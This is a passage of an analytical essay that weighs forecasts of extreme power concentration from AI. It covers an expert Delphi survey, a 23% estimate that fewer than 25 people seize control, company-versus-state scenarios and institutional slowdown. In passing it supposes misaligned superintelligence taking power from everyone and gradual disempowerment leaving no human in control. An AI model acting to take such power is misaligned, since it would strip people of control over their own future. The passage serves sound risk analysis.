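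The threshold for catastrophe was also fairly low. An outcome qualified if it involved more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion (less than a thousandth of the world's annual output), the collapse of democracy worldwide or permanent authoritarian rule. An expert who expected AI monopolies to overcharge their customers by $150 billion and one who expected a world dictatorship could both have chosen "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues admit that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

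The study defined "competitive dynamics" as companies or states rushing to gain an advantage and releasing unsafe AI as a result. This also differs somewhat from the race between rival blocs, because an expert could consider such a rush very likely and still doubt that any bloc would dominate the others.

The panel may also have been unusually worried. Only 20% of the 826 people whom the researchers invited or colleagues nominated completed the survey, and other participants volunteered. In earlier research on long-range forecasts, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with the best prediction records) did. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one tournament counted only disasters that killed at least 800 million people. Much of the gap between these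 estimates and the panel's could therefore come from the definition of catastrophe rather than the choice of participants.

The experts also disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. They agreed much more on who was exposed to power centralisation, and reached a consensus that AI users are extremely vulnerable.

For most of the 24 risks, the experts assigned the main responsibility for prevention to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is awkward for power centralisation, because AI companies and governments are also the most likely to gain from it. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition could weaken both safeguards by pushing developers to cut back on precautions and press governments for looser rules.

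### An estimate for each route to a small ruling group

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment. The paper appeared in the newsletter of the research group Forethought on 26 November, and "nonplus" is the author's LessWrong username.

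Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. If the routes don't overlap, that leaves 15 of the total 23 percentage points for the other routes. Heads of government are involved in most of the 23 points, so they must be involved in at least three-quarters of those 15.

The table shows the two routes nonplus considers largest and the company-only routes. The obstacle for companies comes from nonplus, and the other obstacles follow from the evidence on chips, coups and courts.

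| Route | Estimated chance | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | One of the two largest | The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China |
| A democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company | One of the two largest | Courts, legislators, rival companies and officers can refuse to cooperate |
| The leader of an AI company takes control without a government | About 8% in total | The company's own government can see the danger and has the means to stop it |

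China's shortage of chips is a weak reason to give the autocratic route less weight, because the estimate covers the rest of the century and a lead in 2026 is weak evidence of who will lead in 2060. The route through a democratic government fits the finding that alliances between companies and the state are more common than open conflict.

All these figures depend on one person's judgement. nonplus calls the ranges wide and says they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can make the guesses consistent, but it adds no evidence. Listing the routes may also have raised the total. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people tend to consider an event more likely when somebody spells out the ways it could happen.

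The low figure for companies is the easiest to dispute. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power. She expects that every country's armed forces will eventually depend completely on AI for protection against other countries' AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now within a few months of each other, so a government can switch between them, but an intelligence explosion could remove that option.

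A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on the government's response. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of gaining a large enough lead and, if it does, a 20% chance of overcoming its government's resistance. The chance of both is 8%. If the government already relied on the company's AI for its defence, the company's chance of overcoming resistance might be 50%, which would raise the overall chance to 20%. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports the lower estimate of a company's chance against its government for now, because the Pentagon could do without Claude. It doesn't show what would happen if one company had the only AI that could defend the country.

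### What the 23% contributes to the overall risk

The 23% applies only if both of its assumptions hold. Let p be the chance that they do, and q the chance that a group of fewer than 25 takes control anyway if they don't. The overall chance is

0.23p + q(1 − p)

If p is 50%, the first term is 0.23 × 0.5 = 11.5%. If q is 2%, the second term adds one percentage point, for a total of 12.5%. The first term varies with p as follows:

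| Chance that both assumptions hold | Contribution of all routes | Contribution of company-only routes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 4% |
| 80% | 18.4% | 6.4% |

p is the chance of superintelligence multiplied by the chance that alignment is solved if superintelligence arrives. Someone who is certain of superintelligence but gives alignment even odds gets 50%, as does someone who gives superintelligence even odds and is certain that alignment would be solved. Both arrive at the same 11.5%, but in the other half of cases the first expects misaligned superintelligence, which might take power from everybody, while the second expects a century without superintelligence. A lower chance of solving alignment therefore reduces this particular risk without making the future any safer.

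Gradual disempowerment needs its own estimate, because a forecast of takeovers by small groups leaves out the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which no human is in control. The two outcomes exclude each other, so someone who gave a 10% chance to no human being in control could add it to the 11.5% for takeovers and get 21.5%. But in the milder version of gradual disempowerment, a few owners keep their influence. Both estimates could then include the same outcome, and adding them would count it twice.

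The Delphi figures can't fill this gap because they cover only five years and many kinds of harm, and one event could count under several risks. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures as if the risks were independent. For example, if 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. They note that catastrophes are probably correlated and that the study never asked for a combined figure.

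### Whether institutions will slow AI down

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give no probability for extreme concentration, but they dispute an assumption behind many high estimates, that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will matter more than how fast the technology advances. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

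The view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent actors in it. The later article also criticises people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to change and society to become more resilient instead of relying on alignment alone.

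They also question how soon AI could automate AI research, because they see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its progress on open-ended ones. In their first tests, which they plan to repeat with newer models, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports partly support these doubts, because people at both companies still choose the research priorities. A wider gap would make an intelligence explosion less likely, and so would also make it less likely that one company or country suddenly takes the lead.

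Slow institutions are a better defence against techno-feudalism and gradual disempowerment than against a small group seizing power. The first two require thousands of firms and public offices to adopt AI, so delays there would give voters and courts time to react. A small group might need only an AI laboratory and part of the armed forces, and both can change quickly, as the spread of Claude in Anthropic's research and of Maven in the armed forces showed.

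Institutions that are slow to adopt AI can also be slow to protect people from it, as the RealPage case showed. Anyone who expects people to lose their leverage before the law adapts could reasonably put the chance of a lasting autocracy well above 23%. They would be assuming that unemployed voters lose political influence, that companies can weaken new laws faster than legislators pass them, and that foreign rivals don't interfere. The first assumption is the most doubtful, as the example of pensioners suggests. Kapoor and colleagues assume instead that institutions can reform in time, but they propose a research programme and don't prove that reform will happen.

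### The record of AI forecasters

Some forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists predicted when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems did so in July 2025, well before the superforecasters had expected. The specialists came closer but also expected it to take longer than it did.

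This result slightly weakens one argument for dismissing the Delphi panel. Superforecasters may give lower probabilities of disaster partly because they expect slower progress, and the specialists were more accurate on this question. The result is also a reason not to assume that superintelligence is far off, an assumption that would affect p in the calculation above.

But someone who correctly predicted the gold medals in a mathematics contest might have no idea whether a general would obey an unlawful order or how an appeals court would rule. Faster AI progress also doesn't always concentrate power, since it could give one laboratory a decisive lead or help several competitors catch up.

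Nobody will be able to score the 23% estimate in the same way. Suppose one person gives a small group a 5% chance of taking control and another gives it 23%. If it never happens, the first gave that outcome a 95% chance and the second 77%, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1, so the outcome is only weak evidence for the first forecast. Forecasters could test their political judgement sooner on smaller questions, such as whether the US government will merge the country's leading AI projects, whether Congress will limit who can command automated weapons, or whether China's share of computing power will reach 20% by 2030.
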